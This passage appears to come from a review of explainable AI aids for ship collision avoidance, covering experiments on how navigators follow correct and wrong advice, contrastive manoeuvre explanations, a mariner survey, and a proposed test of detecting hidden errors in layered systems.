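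The students' caution did not help overall. A student who followed every recommendation to turn would have chosen the better direction 75 per cent of the time. At the reported rates, the students could have chosen it at most 67 per cent of the time, because they rejected a quarter of the good recommendations and accepted more than half of the bad ones.

The results for wrong advice should be interpreted with caution. Students who followed it passed the other ship at more than twice the distance of those who rejected it, so the "wrong" turn was apparently not more dangerous. The report's average rate of following wrong advice is also higher than its separate rates for left and right turns, which is impossible if all three rates cover the same trials.

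An explanation given in advance may work better. In another experiment in the same report, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the collision regulations into account. They followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in an earlier study. But the researchers had changed both the aid's method and the instructions, so the improvement may not come from the explanation. The students followed correct advice 72 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than wrong advice.

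*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) compared the two approaches in a task with uncrewed vehicles. Showing how the aid had calculated each vehicle's score helped people use its advice more accurately, but showing its confidence did not. This suggests that reasons are more useful than a single number, at least when people can check them on the screen.

All these experiments tested responses to wrong advice from a single aid. They did not ask anyone to trace the error to a stage.

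### Comparing the manoeuvre with an alternative

A contrastive explanation gives a navigator a reason for a manoeuvre that they can check. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents explanations that compare the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as slowing down. The planner adds up seven costs for each possible manoeuvre, including the risk of collision, breaches of the regulations and departures from the planned course, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

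The explanation mentions only the cost on which the proposal has the largest advantage. If *f* is one of the costs, *τ*\* the proposed manoeuvre and *τ*′ the alternative in situation *S*, it chooses

$$f_{\text{exp}}=\arg\max_f\,\bigl[f(S,\tau')-f(S,\tau^*)\bigr].$$

Suppose the planner gives two manoeuvres these costs:

| Cost | Proposed turn | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 10 | 45 |
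| Breach of the regulations | 0 | 20 |
| Departure from the planned course | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 70 |

The turn's largest advantage over slowing down is the 35 points for collision risk. A navigator would not know what 35 points means, so the system gives the distance at which the ships would pass. It does not mention that slowing down would also break a rule, or that the turn takes the ship further off course.

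Four experienced officers each watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind. The screen showed the routes on a map, with the explanations and data about the other vessels beside it. After each video, the officers accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre.

The navigators generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to make their decision. Their ratings also suggested that the explanations added to their workload and could slow their reactions. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first, simple encounter because the planned track was clear enough, while another thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues therefore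 suggest showing explanations on request.

The officers accepted 12 of the system's 16 proposals, but three of the four officers declined its proposal for an encounter with two oncoming ships. They wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that would break a rule. Explaining the planner's costs could not settle this disagreement, because the planner could not negotiate with other ships.

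This exploratory study shows what four officers thought of the explanations. Because all four saw them, it does not show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. Jose and colleagues also warn that some of the enthusiasm may come from novelty.

The simulated system knew the other vessels' exact positions, so the study could not test detection errors. Such an error could reverse the comparison between a proposed track and the original route, and the comparison would look just as convincing. Suppose the proposed track appears to pass 500 metres east of another ship, and the original route 100 metres west of it. The system would explain that the turn increases the distance from 100 to 500 metres. If the other ship is really 400 metres further east than its detected position, the turn brings the ships within 100 metres of each other, while the original route would have kept them 500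 metres apart. To find the mistake, the navigator would need to see the detecting layer or have an independent radar reading.

### What mariners say they fear

Mariners are aware of this risk. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) collected 66 completed survey responses from maritime professionals and nautical students between December 2025 and April 2026. About half the respondents were captains or officers of the watch, who are in charge of navigation during their shift.

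Respondents looked at still images of one simple and one crowded encounter and described what they would do. They then saw the same images with a recommendation from a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The researchers had prepared these explanations by hand to match the correct decision.

Respondents found the assistant easy to understand. On a five-point scale, they tended to disagree that it was unreliable or deceptive, but were neutral about positive statements of trust. Their trust did not differ detectably between the simple and crowded encounters. Most said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, which is unsurprising because their own decisions already mostly matched the expected ones.

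In written comments, some navigators valued the assistant as a way to save time or give young officers confidence. Others worried about failed sensors, false satellite positions and jammed signals. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic.

The comments are useful for choosing what to test, but the survey can't show how people would respond to a faulty assistant, because the assistant in the survey never gave bad advice. Trust ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. In Pharmer and colleagues' experiment with 72 students, differences in trust accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the aid.

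### The missing test of a hidden error

No experiment with operators, at sea or in any other field, appears to have compared stage-by-stage explanations with a single end-to-end explanation. None appears to have tested whether operators find an error planted in an early stage when they are given a plausible explanation of a later stage. Three studies cover parts of the question.

*HEXAR* (2026) compares ways of generating explanations for a robot with five modules. The most accurate method selected the module relevant to the question and used only that module's explanation. Combining the explanations of all the modules was less accurate, and giving a language model the information from the whole robot at once was slightly worse still. In the combined explanations, faults that the planner's explanation had wrongly included appeared beside the real cause. A layered display could mislead a navigator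 in the same way if it always showed every layer. These results measure the accuracy of the explanations, not an operator's success in finding a fault.

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) tested people's ability to diagnose faults. It recruited 45 people online and showed them simulations of a robot failing at tasks in an office. People who received an explanation of the error were better at identifying the failure and its solution than those who didn't. Explanations generated by a model worked as well as ones written by the researchers. The misclassified fishing boat is harder to catch than the robot's visible failures because nothing has visibly gone wrong and the explanation supports the mistake.

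The study closest to the case of a hidden error comes from air traffic control. In *Ecological interface design*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) studied how people diagnose faults in automated advice for keeping aircraft apart. Such advice can be wrong if it relies on unreliable data, such as an incorrect position or planned route for an aircraft. Sixteen participants monitored the automation using a display of the possible solutions to a conflict. The display was meant to help them judge the advice for themselves, which differs from explaining each of the automation's stages.

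A direct test at sea could use the fishing boat. Navigators would supervise a system through many encounters, most without faults. In a few, the detecting stage would pass on one wrong value, such as "motor vessel". One group would see the layers, another would see a single explanation of the manoeuvre, and a third would see only the manoeuvre. The researchers could then compare how often each group accepted good and bad proposals, as in the calculation for Caskade, and whether navigators who rejected a bad one could name the faulty stage.

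The result is hard to predict. The layers would show the wrong label on the screen, where a navigator could check it against the boat, but they would also show a sound reason for standing on, which might persuade the navigator not to look.
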